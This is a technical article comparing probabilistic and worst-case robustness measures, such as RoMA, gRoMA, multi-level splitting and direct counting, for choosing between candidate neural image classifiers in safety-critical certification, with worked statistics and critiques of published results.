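# Robustness measures for comparing candidate neural classifiers for safety-critical certification

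## Why equally accurate classifiers may differ in robustness

A neural classifier is a function, learned from labelled examples, that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might assign a camera image to a type of road sign. Engineers would like to use such classifiers in aircraft, cars and medical devices, where a wrong answer can hurt someone. They may finish development with several trained networks, called candidates, that could all do the same job. Engineers usually compare candidates by accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network labels correctly. Two equally accurate candidates can still behave very differently when the input contains a little noise. Robustness is the ability to keep the same answer under such small disturbances.

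### Inputs, outputs and perturbations

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, one brightness value for each pixel and colour. A classifier with $n$ input numbers and $m$ classes is a function $N:\mathbb{R}^n\to\mathbb{R}^m$ that outputs a confidence score for each class. Its answer for input $x$ is the class with the highest score, written $\arg\max N(x)$. For example, if a sign classifier outputs 0.70 for "stop", 0.25 for "yield" and 0.05 for "parking", its answer is "stop". Despite the name, a confidence score is not a measure of reliability, since a network can give 0.99 to a wrong class.

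A perturbation is a change to the input. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, mention two ordinary causes, scratches on a camera lens and disruptions in communication. An attacker can also compute a perturbation deliberately. In either case, researchers call the perturbed input adversarial if it is very close to a correctly classified input and the network misclassifies it.

"Very close" needs a measure of distance, and most work on robustness scores uses the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single input number. Suppose noise changes a grey image of four pixels from brightness 0.20, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1, to 0.23, 0.50, 0.86 and 0.41. The changes are 0.03, 0, 0.04 and 0.01, so the L∞ distance is 0.04. Changing all four pixels by 0.04 gives the same distance, while changing only one pixel by 0.5 gives 0.5. The perturbation size ε is the largest distance allowed.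 Levy and Katz mostly use ε = 0.04, about ten steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

With these pieces the standard definition is short. A network $N$ is locally robust at an input $x_0$, for perturbation size ε, if

$$\forall x:\ \lVert x-x_0\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ \arg\max N(x)=\arg\max N(x_0).$$

A network is locally robust at an input $x_0$ if no perturbation of $x_0$ up to size ε changes the predicted class. This property is binary and concerns only that input. It doesn't depend on the true class, so a network that predicts the same wrong class for $x_0$ and every input within ε of it is still locally robust there.

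Robust accuracy addresses that last point and summarises many inputs at once. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that a network both classifies an input correctly and is locally robust at it. In practice, one counts the inputs in a test set that meet both conditions. If a candidate labels 95 of 100 test inputs correctly and is locally robust at 60 of those 95, its robust accuracy is 60%. Robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy at ε = 0 and stays the same or falls as ε grows.

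Robust accuracy is hard to compute exactly for large networks. A program that tries to prove local robustness will leave some inputs undecided, so the share it proves robust is a lower bound on robust accuracy. An attack program that searches for harmful perturbations can miss some, so the share of inputs that survive it is an upper bound. Published "robustness" percentages include both kinds of bound, and proving that 50% of inputs are robust is a much stronger result than finding that 50% survive an attack.

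### How the two qualities come apart

Accuracy measures whether test inputs fall on the correct side of the boundary between classes, while robustness depends on how far from the boundary they fall. That distance depends on the gap between the top two confidence scores and on how fast the scores can change as the input moves. Suppose two candidates give the same scores on an unperturbed image, 0.7 for "stop" and 0.3 for the runner-up. In the first candidate, no score can change by more than 2 per unit of L∞ distance, so the gap of 0.4 closes at a rate of at most 4, and no perturbation smaller than 0.1 can change the prediction. If the limit for the second candidate is 20, the same calculation guarantees its prediction only for perturbations smaller than 0.01.

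In practice, equally accurate classifiers can differ greatly in robustness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. All reached a test accuracy of about 99.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. They then ran a proving program on the first 100 test images at ε = 0.007. It proved local robustness for 54.3 images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 between networks. Images with no verdict after five minutes counted as unproved, so some of this spread may reflect how easy a network is to analyse rather than how robust it is. The effect was milder on a second task, detecting frost in images of Mars, but the proved share still varied many times more than accuracy, by 4.9 to 11.8 points depending on ε, compared with 0.198 points.

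Networks with different architectures can also be similarly accurate but differ in robustness. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) lists four networks trained in the ordinary way on photographs in a hundred classes. VGG-16-BN and DenseNet-161 had accuracies of 82.5% and 83.3%, but under an attack of strength 0.25 on that study's scale, these fell to 41.4% and 57.5%. ResNet-50 was less accurate than VGG-16-BN without an attack (79.0%) but more accurate under attack (45.9%), so choosing between those two by ordinary accuracy would have selected the less robust network.

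### Worst case and average case

Local robustness is a worst-case property, because a classifier lacks it if even one perturbation within size ε is harmful. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) compares the question of whether any harmful perturbation exists within the allowed size with the question of how likely a randomly drawn perturbation is to cause harm. The second question is answered by a probability, which is defined only once the distribution of perturbations has been specified.

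The answers can differ because, as Brau and colleagues point out, harmful perturbations are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports both for networks of one architecture trained in different ways on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. The noise columns below give the average probability that a correctly classified image remains so under uniform random noise of the stated size.

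| Training method | Accuracy | Correct under strongest attack | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.08 | Noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 76.2% | 47.1% |
| With random noise added | 94.2% | 0% | 99.1% | 90.9% | 70.5% |
| Against computed attacks | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.9% |

The first two networks differ in accuracy by less than a point, and the strongest attack reduces both to zero, so a worst-case score gives no reason to prefer either. Under random noise of 0.12, however, one keeps 70% of its correct answers and the other 47%. At noise of 0.03, all three networks score within two points of one another, and only the attack separates the third from the other two. Making the third network robust lowered its accuracy by about eleven points.

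Whether worst-case or average-case robustness matters more depends on what threatens the system. Zhao ties the worst case to security, where someone is looking for the harmful perturbation, and the average case to reliability, where keeping the risk below an acceptable level is enough. Mangal (2019) had already argued in *Robustness of Neural Networks* that worst-case definitions are too strong for practical networks to satisfy, and that real inputs come from non-adversarial distributions. Levy and Katz argue that a widely deployed aerospace system that runs for years is more likely to meet random disturbances than crafted ones.

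That argument is persuasive, but it depends heavily on the noise model. Levy and Katz allow any distribution and by default draw perturbations uniformly from all those of size at most ε. A lens scratch instead alters a connected streak of pixels, perhaps by a large amount, and a change of 0.5 in ten pixels lies far outside an L∞ limit of 0.04. An average-case score is therefore only as realistic as the disturbances used to compute it. A worst-case proof covers every disturbance up to size ε, whatever its shape, but it does not cover the scratch either, because the scratch exceeds that limit.

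### Two meanings of certification

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee about a network's output on stated inputs. For Brau and colleagues, it is a radius, computed for one input, within which the predicted class cannot change. They stress that it shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Regulatory certification, by contrast, is an institutional act. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) defines it in the standard way, as a third party's written assurance that a product, process or service meets specified requirements.

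A network can have a certificate for every test input and still not be approved, for instance because the test inputs were wrong. Zhao adds that safety is a property of the whole system, including its redundancy, fail-safes and human oversight, which no evaluation of the network alone captures. A robustness score of either kind is at most one piece of the evidence an authority considers.

### Criticality, and why classes may need separate requirements

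Safety engineers set the tolerable failure rate for each part according to how bad the consequences of a failure would be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, sorts failure conditions into five grades of severity, from no safety effect to catastrophic, and lowers the allowed probability as severity rises. Minor failures may be probable, but catastrophic ones must be extremely improbable, on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. Levy and Katz take jet engines as their model. Engines are known to fail occasionally, so manufacturers calculate the mean time between failures and use it in a safety analysis of the whole system. The approach for road vehicles is somewhat different. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, derives its integrity levels from severity, exposure and controllability, not from a component's failure rate,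 according to slides from the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center.

Levy and Katz extend the idea from subsystems to the classes of a single classifier. For a network that classifies traffic signs, a user might require a high robustness score for stop signs and accept a lower one for parking signs, because missing a stop sign can send a car into crossing traffic, while misreading a parking sign will more likely lead to a fine.

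This extension is an analogy, not an existing rule. The FAA attaches probabilities to an aircraft's failure conditions, not to output labels, so someone has to work out which misclassifications lead to which failures. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) does this for road signs with a severity matrix graded from 0 to 2. In one of its two sign collections, reading a stop sign as a speed limit has a severity of 2, while reading it as a danger sign has a severity of 0. The harm depends on both the true label and the predicted one, but a single threshold for "stop" treats both mistakes alike.

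Per-class requirements are useful because networks are more robust on some classes than on others. Across 17 CIFAR-10 networks, *GF-Score* (2026) found that "cat" was the least robust class in 13 and "automobile" the most robust in 10. Much of the weakness evidently comes from the task, so changing candidates will not remove it. The choice of candidate still matters, though, because some other class was weakest in the remaining four networks. Accuracy can also be uneven. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) compared networks with the tables of an aircraft collision-avoidance system and found the networks markedly worse in the regions where a correct advisory matters most for safety, which their average accuracy did not reveal.

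### What must be the same before candidates can be compared

When several candidate classifiers perform the same function with similar accuracy, choosing between them requires some other criterion. This situation is common in machine learning and is known as "model multiplicity". *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) describes it as the existence of many equally good models that differ in individual predictions or other properties. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) presents a tool that extends RoMA from single inputs to whole classes. Levy et al. expect such robustness scores to help regulators compare candidate networks, although they evaluated only one network. Such a comparison is meaningful only if four ingredients of the score are the same for every candidate.

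Robustness scores can mislead when each network is scored on a different set of inputs. Zhang and colleagues average their noise scores only over images that each network initially classifies correctly, and gRoMA also skips misclassified samples. This avoids rewarding a network for being consistently wrong, but it also leaves the hard images that a network misclassifies out of its average. In the table above, at noise of 0.08, the network trained against attacks scores 97.9% and the one trained with random noise scores 90.9%. Counting every initially misclassified image as a failure means multiplying each score by the network's accuracy. The scores then become 82.1% and 85.6%, which reverses the order.

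A robustness comparison must fix both the size and the distribution of the perturbations. Zhang and colleagues also trained one network with Gaussian noise and another with Laplace noise, two bell-like distributions with different tails, and their accuracies were 93.3% and 93.6%. Under uniform noise of 0.08, the Laplace-trained network leads by a tenth of a percentage point; at 0.12, the Gaussian-trained one leads by nearly a point. These margins are tiny, but close candidates are the ones that need a tie-breaker. The shape of the noise has a bigger effect. At 0.12, the ordinarily trained network's score falls from 47.1% under uniform noise to 30.6% under Gaussian noise.

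Aggregation combines the results for individual inputs into one number. An average lets very stable inputs make up for fragile ones. An alternative is to report the share of inputs whose probability of staying correct reaches some threshold, such as 99%. At noise of 0.03, the ordinarily trained network and the one trained with random noise differ by 1.5 points on the average (97.6% against 99.1%) and by about 5 points on the threshold measure (89.8% against 94.9%). Both summaries are valid, but the threshold measure is more relevant to an engineer worried about a few very fragile inputs.

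Finally, the error bound limits how far a score computed from a sample may lie from its true value. For a proportion near one half measured on 100 randomly drawn test inputs, the standard error is five percentage points, so a three-point lead could easily disappear on a new sample. Testing all candidates on the same inputs reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it. gRoMA reports an error bound with each class score, but the bound holds only if the sampled inputs represent those the system will meet in use.

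## Scoring one input: how often random noise changes the answer

The simplest average-case score concerns a single test input. Levy and Katz define a point score, written plr for "probabilistic local robustness", as the probability that random noise of size at most ε causes no confident misclassification. For a network $N$ and an input $x_0$ it is

$$\mathrm{plr}_{\delta,\varepsilon}(N,x_0)=P_{x:\lVert x-x_0\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big[\arg\max N(x)=\arg\max N(x_0)\ \text{ or }\ \max N(x)<\delta\big].$$

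RoMA counts a noisy copy of the input as a failure only if the network changes its label and gives the new label a confidence of at least δ, the confidence parameter. Levy and Katz reason that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when confidence is low, so only confident mistakes go unnoticed. They use δ = 0.6 in their experiments.

### RoMA step by step

RoMA estimates the point score from a modest number of noisy copies, usually 1,000. It needs only the network's outputs, not its weights.

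1. Draw the copies at random, by default uniformly, each within ε of the original input.
2. Run each copy through the network and record the highest confidence given to any wrong label, meaning any label other than the one the network gave the original input. Levy and Katz call this value hic, for "highest incorrect confidence".
3. Use the Anderson-Darling test to check whether the recorded values look normally distributed.
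4. If they don't, apply the Box-Cox transformation and test again. If the values still don't look normal, return "fail" and no score.
5. Compute the mean and standard deviation, and read from the normal curve the probability that a new value stays below δ.

Counting failures uses only whether each copy passed. RoMA also uses how close each copy came to failing, so it can estimate failure rates too small to show up in the sample. This requires assuming a shape for the distribution, and steps 3 and 4 check that assumption.

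The Anderson-Darling test compares the share of recorded values below each point with the share that a normal curve predicts, giving extra weight to differences at the two ends. Levy and Katz accept the values as normal only if the test returns more than 0.15. If that result is a p-value, truly normal data would deviate from the curve at least this much in more than 15% of samples.

The Box-Cox transformation stretches or compresses the scale on which the values lie:

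$$\mathrm{BoxCox}_\lambda(x)=\begin{cases}(x^\lambda-1)/\lambda & \lambda\neq 0\\ \ln x & \lambda=0.\end{cases}$$

Software picks the λ that brings the values closest to a normal distribution. The transformation keeps the values in the same order, so RoMA can also transform δ and compare the values with it on the new scale.

### A worked example

For one test image, Levy and Katz drew 10,000 copies at ε = 0.04. The recorded values passed the normality test without a transformation, with a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold therefore lies

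$$z=\frac{0.6-0.499}{0.059}=1.71$$

standard deviations above the mean, and a normal curve has 95.7% of its area below that point. The paper prints 1.741 and 95.91%, which would follow from a standard deviation of 0.058. In a second example, which needed Box-Cox with λ = 0.534, the paper gives z = 3.71 and a score of 99.98%. The normal curve gives 99.99% for that z. The gap looks trivial, but it is the difference between two failures in 10,000 copies and one.

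The first example also shows how much the point score depends on δ. Under the same fitted curve, some wrong label gets a confidence above 0.5 in about 49% of the copies. Confidence scores normally add up to 1, so a label above 0.5 is always the network's answer. Noise therefore changes the answer about half the time, even though the input's point score is 95.7%. That score is reassuring only if the system sets aside answers with a confidence below 0.6.

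Suppose engineers compare two candidates that always choose the same labels, but one is less confident throughout. Fewer of its mistakes reach 0.6 confidence, so its point scores are higher, although it makes just as many mistakes. It would also send the operator more warnings, which the point score doesn't count.

### Results on 10,000 images, and the missing scores

Levy and Katz tested RoMA on VGG16, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10. The recorded values looked normally distributed without a transformation for only 1,282 of the 10,000 test images (under 13%), so the method relies heavily on Box-Cox. In separate experiments, the average point score fell as ε increased and rose with more training. A third experiment, which broke the scores down by class, took 37 minutes for all 10,000 images.

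RoMA completed 82% of its queries in the experiment with varying ε and 90.48% in the one broken down by class. The other queries returned "fail", so the averages leave them out. This could bias the averages, because Levy and Katz found that Box-Cox failed more often at very small and very large ε. They suspect that tiny perturbations give nearly the same value for every copy, and that very large ones spread the values almost evenly. If so, the inputs missing at small ε may be unusually stable, and leaving them out would make the network look worse than it is. At large ε, leaving out the failures could make it look better than it is.

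If the scored 90.48% of inputs failed 2% of the time on average and the unscored ones failed 10% of the time, the true average failure rate would be 2.8%, not 2%. Two candidates will probably also have different unscored inputs, so their averages would cover different parts of the test set. When an input can't be scored, Levy and Katz suggest using a larger sample or a different input. However, a larger sample makes the normality test more sensitive to small departures from normality, and a different input changes what the average describes.

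### The comparison with Exact Count

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compares RoMA with Exact Count, a formal method that calculates the failure probability instead of estimating it. Exact Count splits the input space into smaller and smaller pieces until it can prove each piece entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the volume of the unsafe ones. The point score in this comparison has no confidence threshold, so every change of label counts as a failure. Exact Count finished on six small synthetic networks.

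| Network | Exact score | RoMA score | Difference (points) | Exact Count time | RoMA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2_20 | 79.12% | 79.24% | +0.12 | 794 s | 487 s |
| 2_56 | 44.56% | 45.56% | +1.00 | 374 s | 458 s |
| 2_68 | 31.80% | 32.06% | +0.26 | 211 s | 466 s |
| 5_09 | 89.40% | 90.36% | +0.96 | 2,636 s | 467 s |
| 5_50 | 49.67% | 49.52% | −0.15 | 3,696 s | 486 s |
| 5_95 | 4.65% | 4.59% | −0.06 | 3,561 s | 444 s |

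RoMA's score was within one percentage point of Exact Count's every time, although Exact Count was faster on two of the networks. In six further cases, Exact Count timed out after 24 hours. One was another synthetic network, 10_76, which RoMA scored at 22.78%. The other five were networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and RoMA scored them between 97.21% and 99.18% in at most 915 seconds. Levy and colleagues describe these results as accurate, but there are no exact values to compare them with, so these six cases demonstrate only RoMA's speed.

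Even the six completed comparisons provide little evidence about safety-critical use, because every one of these networks fails more than 10% of the time. The normal curve is supposed to be useful when failures are too rare to count, and none of the six cases tests that. At these higher failure rates, simply counting failures among 1,000 random copies has a standard error of roughly 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, so it would match the exact values about as well as the normal curve does.

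A further experiment in the same paper compared two versions of a language model that labels sentences as positive or negative, using typing errors as the perturbation. The recorded values did not look normally distributed even after a Box-Cox transformation. Levy and colleagues still computed scores from 500 sentences with 500 variants each, and obtained 94.44% and 93.94%. There are few enough possible single-letter errors that they could also test them all on the full set of 1,821 sentences, which gave 94.61% and 93.84%. The sample therefore ranked the two versions correctly, which is encouraging for comparing candidates, but the failure rates were 5 to 6% and the values lacked the normality that RoMA's guarantee requires.

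### What a normality test can show about rare failures

An Anderson-Darling test on 1,000 values can detect a distribution that is visibly not normal in the range where those values lie, but it provides almost no information about events that occur once in 10,000 copies. The test therefore doesn't guarantee the soundness of RoMA's scores, although Levy and Katz write that it does.

In an invented example, the recorded values for 9,999 of every 10,000 copies follow a normal curve with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.05. In the remaining copy, a wrong label gets a confidence of 0.9. A sample of 1,000 misses these bad copies about 90% of the time, and its values then pass the normality test as easily as truly normal data. The threshold of 0.6 is six standard deviations above the mean, so RoMA then reports a failure rate of about one in a billion. The true rate is 1 in 10,000, about 100,000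 times higher.

Real networks may behave better than this, and their confidence scores may well tail off smoothly, but the published experiments don't show whether they do. In the second worked example, the predicted failure rate is one in 10,000, so even the full sample of 10,000 copies would contain only about one failure to check the prediction against. RoMA's score is therefore most trustworthy when failures are common enough to count, because it depends more on the assumed curve as they become rarer.

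### Direct counting

An alternative is direct Monte Carlo, which draws random noisy copies of the input, counts the failures and divides by the number of copies. It needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution and never returns "fail". Levy and Katz reject it because failures are so rare that a reasonably accurate estimate would take too many samples.

This objection is good for a very stable input, since the number of copies needed grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the failure probability. It is much weaker for averages. The average failure rates in Levy and Katz's per-class results ranged from 0.6% to 2.9%, and counting failures across many images can measure rates of that size. RoMA already draws the copies, so counting the failures among them would take almost no extra computation. The count would give an average that includes every input and a direct check on the fitted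 curves.

Mu and Lim (2024), in *Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification*, test only whether an input's failure rate is above or below a chosen limit, such as one harmful copy in 10,000. They keep sampling around the input until an exact binomial test gives an answer. A network's score is the share of inputs below the limit. This method needs many more samples than RoMA, but because it counts failures, its error probability comes from the binomial distribution and doesn't depend on how the confidence scores are distributed.

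### Rare-event sampling

When failures are too rare to count, an engineer can look for them in stages, using a technique called multi-level splitting. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied it to neural networks. Zhao lists fifteen papers since 2019 that estimate failure probabilities of this general kind, and several of them use the technique.

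The method measures how close each noisy copy is to failing by subtracting the original label's score from the highest score among the wrong labels. A result of zero or more is a failure. The program draws 10,000 copies, sets a cut-off that keeps the tenth closest to failing, and duplicates those to restore the original number. It then moves every copy at random, rejecting any move that takes a copy below the cut-off. It repeats the process with a higher cut-off each time until the cut-off reaches zero. The estimated failure probability is the product of the shares kept at each stage, so the program never has to estimate a probability below one in ten directly. If it keeps a tenth at each of eight stages and half at the last, the estimate is $0.1^8\times 0.5$, or five in a billion.

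Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. They used 500 safety properties, and formal methods had already determined whether each one held. Of these, 172 had inputs that violated them. Splitting found violations for all 172, while direct counting with ten billion samples missed eight. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for counting.

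*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) reduces the computation the method needs. This version keeps as few as two copies, and at each step it replaces the copy furthest from failing with one that is closer. If no copy has failed after a set number of steps, the program reports that the failure probability is below a limit chosen in advance. The number of network calls grows with the logarithm of 1/p rather than with 1/p. For ResNet50, a large image network, the program needed about 1,500 calls per image on average to test against a limit of $10^{-15}$, and 81 of 100 images passed at ε = 0.02. RoMA uses 1,000 copies per image, so the two methods need similar amounts of computation.

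Levy and Katz mention both of these papers but set them aside as "importance sampling", which is a different technique from splitting. They object that a few samples with very large weights can ruin an importance-sampling estimate, and that such methods usually assume a limit on how fast the network's output can change. The first concern is real, as Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) warn in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that importance sampling on black-box systems can underestimate risk without any diagnostic sign. Webb and colleagues chose splitting because importance sampling works poorly with many inputs, and their method assumes no limit on how fast the output changes.

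The random moves in splitting may explore too little. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, found that the sampler of Webb and colleagues tends to underestimate the failure probability. On a digit-reading network, it needed about 500 moves per copy at each stage to match a reference value. A sampler guided by the network's gradients, which show how to change the input to bring it closer to failure, needed 10. On ResNet18, an image network with about 11 million parameters, the unguided sampler returned a probability of zero even at generous settings. The 2021 method also passed nine of 225 ACAS Xu cases that a formal verifier had rejected. Tit and colleagues attribute these errors to a limit of $10^{-50}$, which was still too high.

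These errors make a network look safer than it is, just as a badly fitted normal curve can. The better samplers also need the network's gradients, which a supplier may not provide. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses attacks to steer the sampling towards vulnerable inputs. When the decision between candidates is close, it makes sense to run two methods with different weaknesses and investigate any input on which they disagree.

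### Why a high score can coexist with an easy attack

An input with a high point score can still be easy to attack, even if the score is estimated accurately. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, Mu and Lim found that at least 84.2% of inputs had fewer than one harmful copy in 10,000, yet a standard attack failed on only 1.25% of inputs. For a network trained specifically to withstand random noise, the first figure was higher, at 90.63%, but the attack failed on even fewer inputs, 0.71%.

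A simple model explains how this can happen. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of its $n$ input numbers by the same weight $w$, adds up the results and chooses between two labels according to whether the total exceeds a cut-off. Uniform noise changes each number independently by an amount between −ε and ε, which has variance ε²/3. Most of these changes cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total shift is

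$$\sigma = w\varepsilon\sqrt{n/3}.$$

An attacker avoids the cancellation by moving every number by ε in the same direction, which shifts the total by $nw\varepsilon$. The ratio of the two is

$$\frac{nw\varepsilon}{w\varepsilon\sqrt{n/3}}=\sqrt{3n}.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so $n=3{,}072$ and the attacker's shift equals 96 standard deviations of the random shift.

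Suppose an input is so close to the cut-off that an attacker can flip the answer with only a tenth of the allowed perturbation. At ε = 0.04 that is 0.004 per pixel, about one step on the 256-step brightness scale. Random noise of the full size would flip the answer only if it produced a shift of 9.6 standard deviations. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent quantities, the probability of that is below about two in ten million. The input's point score is therefore above 99.9999%, even though a change too small to see can flip the answer.

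The ratio depends on the weights. It falls to √3, about 1.7, if only one pixel matters, and is about 77 for an image of this size if the weights point in a random direction. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves the general result for linear classifiers and extends it to networks whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to the input. The paper's experiments on deep image networks agreed with the predictions. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) had already derived bounds for nonlinear classifiers that depend on how sharply the boundary curves. Because real networks are not linear, the figure of 96 illustrates scale and was not measured on VGG16.

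Zhang and colleagues found broadly the same pattern across 229 models as in the three networks described earlier. Training on random noise protects a model against noise but not against attacks. The candidate with the highest point scores could therefore be easy to attack.

Levy and Katz reply that they set out to measure natural disturbances rather than attacks, and that they consider such disturbances the more realistic threat in aerospace. Webb and colleagues similarly say that when there is an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest harmful input may matter more than how common such inputs are. Measuring only natural disturbances is reasonable for a system whose inputs nobody can tamper with.

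But natural disturbances, such as changes in sunlight or camera exposure, can change many pixels together. In the model above, brightening the whole image by ε is exactly the most effective attack. Franceschi and colleagues show that the gap between a classifier's robustness to random noise and its robustness to an attack also shrinks when the noise is correlated in the direction to which the classifier is sensitive, and in the extreme case it disappears. RoMA can score correlated disturbances if the engineer supplies a distribution that contains them, but its default uniform noise will almost never produce one.

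## Scoring a class: averages and their error

A point score describes one image, but a requirement for stop signs covers every stop sign the system will encounter. gRoMA therefore averages the point scores of sample images from a class.

### gRoMA's definition and procedure

Levy and colleagues start from a strict property, global robustness. A network is globally robust in a region if, for any two inputs there that are at most ε apart, no label's confidence differs by δ or more. The per-class score turns this into a probability for one label. For a network $N$, a label $l$ and a finite set $I$ of labelled examples that represents the input space, it is

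$$\mathrm{pgcr}_{\delta,\varepsilon}(N,l,I)=P_{x_1\in I,\ \lVert x_1-x_2\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big[\,|N(x_1)[l]-N(x_2)[l]|<\delta\,\big],$$

where $N(x)[l]$ is the confidence that the network gives to label $l$. In words, it is the probability that a small random disturbance changes that label's confidence by less than δ.

The tool estimates the score in five steps.

1. Draw $n$ examples of the class at random from $I$.
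2. Skip those that the network misclassifies.
3. Run RoMA on each of the others to get its point score.
4. Average the point scores.
5. Compute a bound on the error of the average, and return both numbers.

Users can replace the average or the error bound with another method. The published algorithm doesn't specify how to handle an example on which RoMA returns "fail".

The procedure estimates something slightly different from what the definition describes. The formula draws $x_1$ from all the examples, while the tool draws only examples of the class. More importantly, the confidence parameter δ has two meanings. In the definition, it is the allowed change in one label's confidence. In the RoMA procedure that gRoMA calls, it is a threshold that the highest confidence in any wrong label must stay below. Levy and colleagues set δ to 0.07 and attribute that value to the RoMA paper, but the experiments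 in that paper use 0.6. The invented examples below show how much the choice matters for noisy copies of a stop sign.

| Noisy copy | Allowed change of 0.07 | Threshold of 0.6 | Threshold of 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" falls from 0.99 to 0.90, best wrong label 0.06 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| "Stop" falls from 0.51 to 0.46, best wrong label 0.48 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| "Stop" falls from 0.82 to 0.80, best wrong label 0.15 | Passes | Passes | Fails |

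The copy in the middle row passes under two of the three rules even though the network's answer changes. In the bottom row the answer stays correct by a wide margin, but the copy fails at a threshold of 0.07. A value of 0.07 makes sense as an allowed change and 0.6 makes sense as a threshold, but the published algorithm passes the same δ to RoMA. It is unclear which event gRoMA's published percentages measure, so they can't be reliably compared directly with RoMA's.

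### Results on two networks

Levy and Katz had already broken RoMA's scores down by class for VGG16, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with ε = 0.04 and a threshold of 0.6. The standard deviation in the table shows how much individual images' point scores differ within a class.

| Class | Average point score | Standard deviation (points) | Average failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 99.390% | 4.26 | 0.610% |
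| Automobile | 99.372% | 3.86 | 0.628% |
| Airplane | 99.143% | 5.18 | 0.857% |
| Horse | 98.606% | 6.09 | 1.394% |
| Deer | 98.586% | 6.25 | 1.414% |
| Frog | 98.524% | 6.39 | 1.476% |
| Ship | 98.389% | 6.63 | 1.611% |
| Dog | 97.233% | 8.58 | 2.767% |
| Bird | 97.226% | 8.87 | 2.774% |
| Cat | 97.112% | 8.77 | 2.888% |

Random noise is almost five times as likely to cause a confident mistake on a cat as on a truck. Levy and Katz call the standard deviations of these two classes very small and take this as a sign that the classes are far apart. In fact both standard deviations are larger than the gap of 2.28 points between the averages. The gap is still convincing, because the uncertainty of an average is its standard error, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of images. RoMA completed 90.48% of its queries, or about 905 per class if the failures were spread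 evenly. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{8.77^2+4.26^2}{905}}=0.32\text{ points},$$

so the gap is about seven standard errors wide. Levy and Katz also ran a t-test and a binomial test, which agreed that the two classes differ.

The same calculation shows that much of the order in the table means little. Cat, bird and dog lie within about a third of a standard error of one another, and so do truck and automobile. The data support the conclusion that cat, bird and dog are less robust than the other seven classes, but not that cat is the least robust.

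The gRoMA experiment used a smaller sample of 100 images per class. Levy and colleagues trained a DenseNet, another standard image network, with 797,788 parameters and 93.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Scoring it at ε = 0.04 took less than 21 minutes per class. Airplane had the highest score, 99.91%, though its images all showed one type of airliner. Cat and ship had the lowest, 99.52%. The tool also gave the probability that each class's score was wrong by more than 5 percentage points. This was below 0.16% for ship, which had the least certain score, and below 0.0005% for five other classes, including airplane.

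Levy and colleagues also used per-class averages to compare two candidates. In 2025 they scored the two versions of the sentiment model again, this time replacing words with others of similar meaning. One version scored higher overall, 97.18% against 96.60%, and on both positive and negative sentences. Its weaker class was positive sentences, while the other version's was negative ones. A user who cares mainly about one class therefore needs the separate figures, although here they lead to the same choice.

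### How gRoMA gets its error bound

A different hundred ship images would give a slightly different average. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to be from the true mean, μ. For $n$ independent values that always lie between $a$ and $b$, with average $\bar X$,

$$P\big(|\bar X-\mu|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\!\left(\frac{-2nt^2}{(b-a)^2}\right).$$

A point score is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1. With 100 images and a tolerance of 0.05, the right-hand side is

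$$2\exp(-2\times100\times0.05^2)=2e^{-0.5}=1.21.$$

This bound is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. At 95% confidence, 100 images give a margin of error of ±13.6 points. A margin of ±5 points requires 738 images for a single class, or 1,199 per class for the margin to hold for ten classes at once. The CIFAR-10 test set has only 1,000 images per class.

Levy and colleagues obtain their much smaller probabilities by replacing the range of 0 to 1 with the average of the point scores plus and minus five standard deviations. If $s$ is the standard deviation, the range is $10s$ wide and the bound becomes $2\exp(-0.005/s^2)$. The 0.16% for ships implies a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, so the range is about 26 points wide instead of 100.

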